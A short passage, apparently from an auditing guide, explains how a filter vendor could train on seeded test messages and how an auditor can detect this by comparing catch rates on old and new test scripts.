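Vendors may also train their filters to pass the test. If the filter runs in the cloud, the vendor receives every seeded message and could train on them unless the contract forbids it. The next round would then measure how well the filter has memorized those messages. An auditor can check for this by mixing old scripts with new ones of similar difficulty. If the filter catches 98 percent of the old ones and 80 percent of the new ones, she should report 80 percent and retire the old scripts. She can then publish them so the firm can challenge any she labeled wrongly and other small firms can use them for practice.
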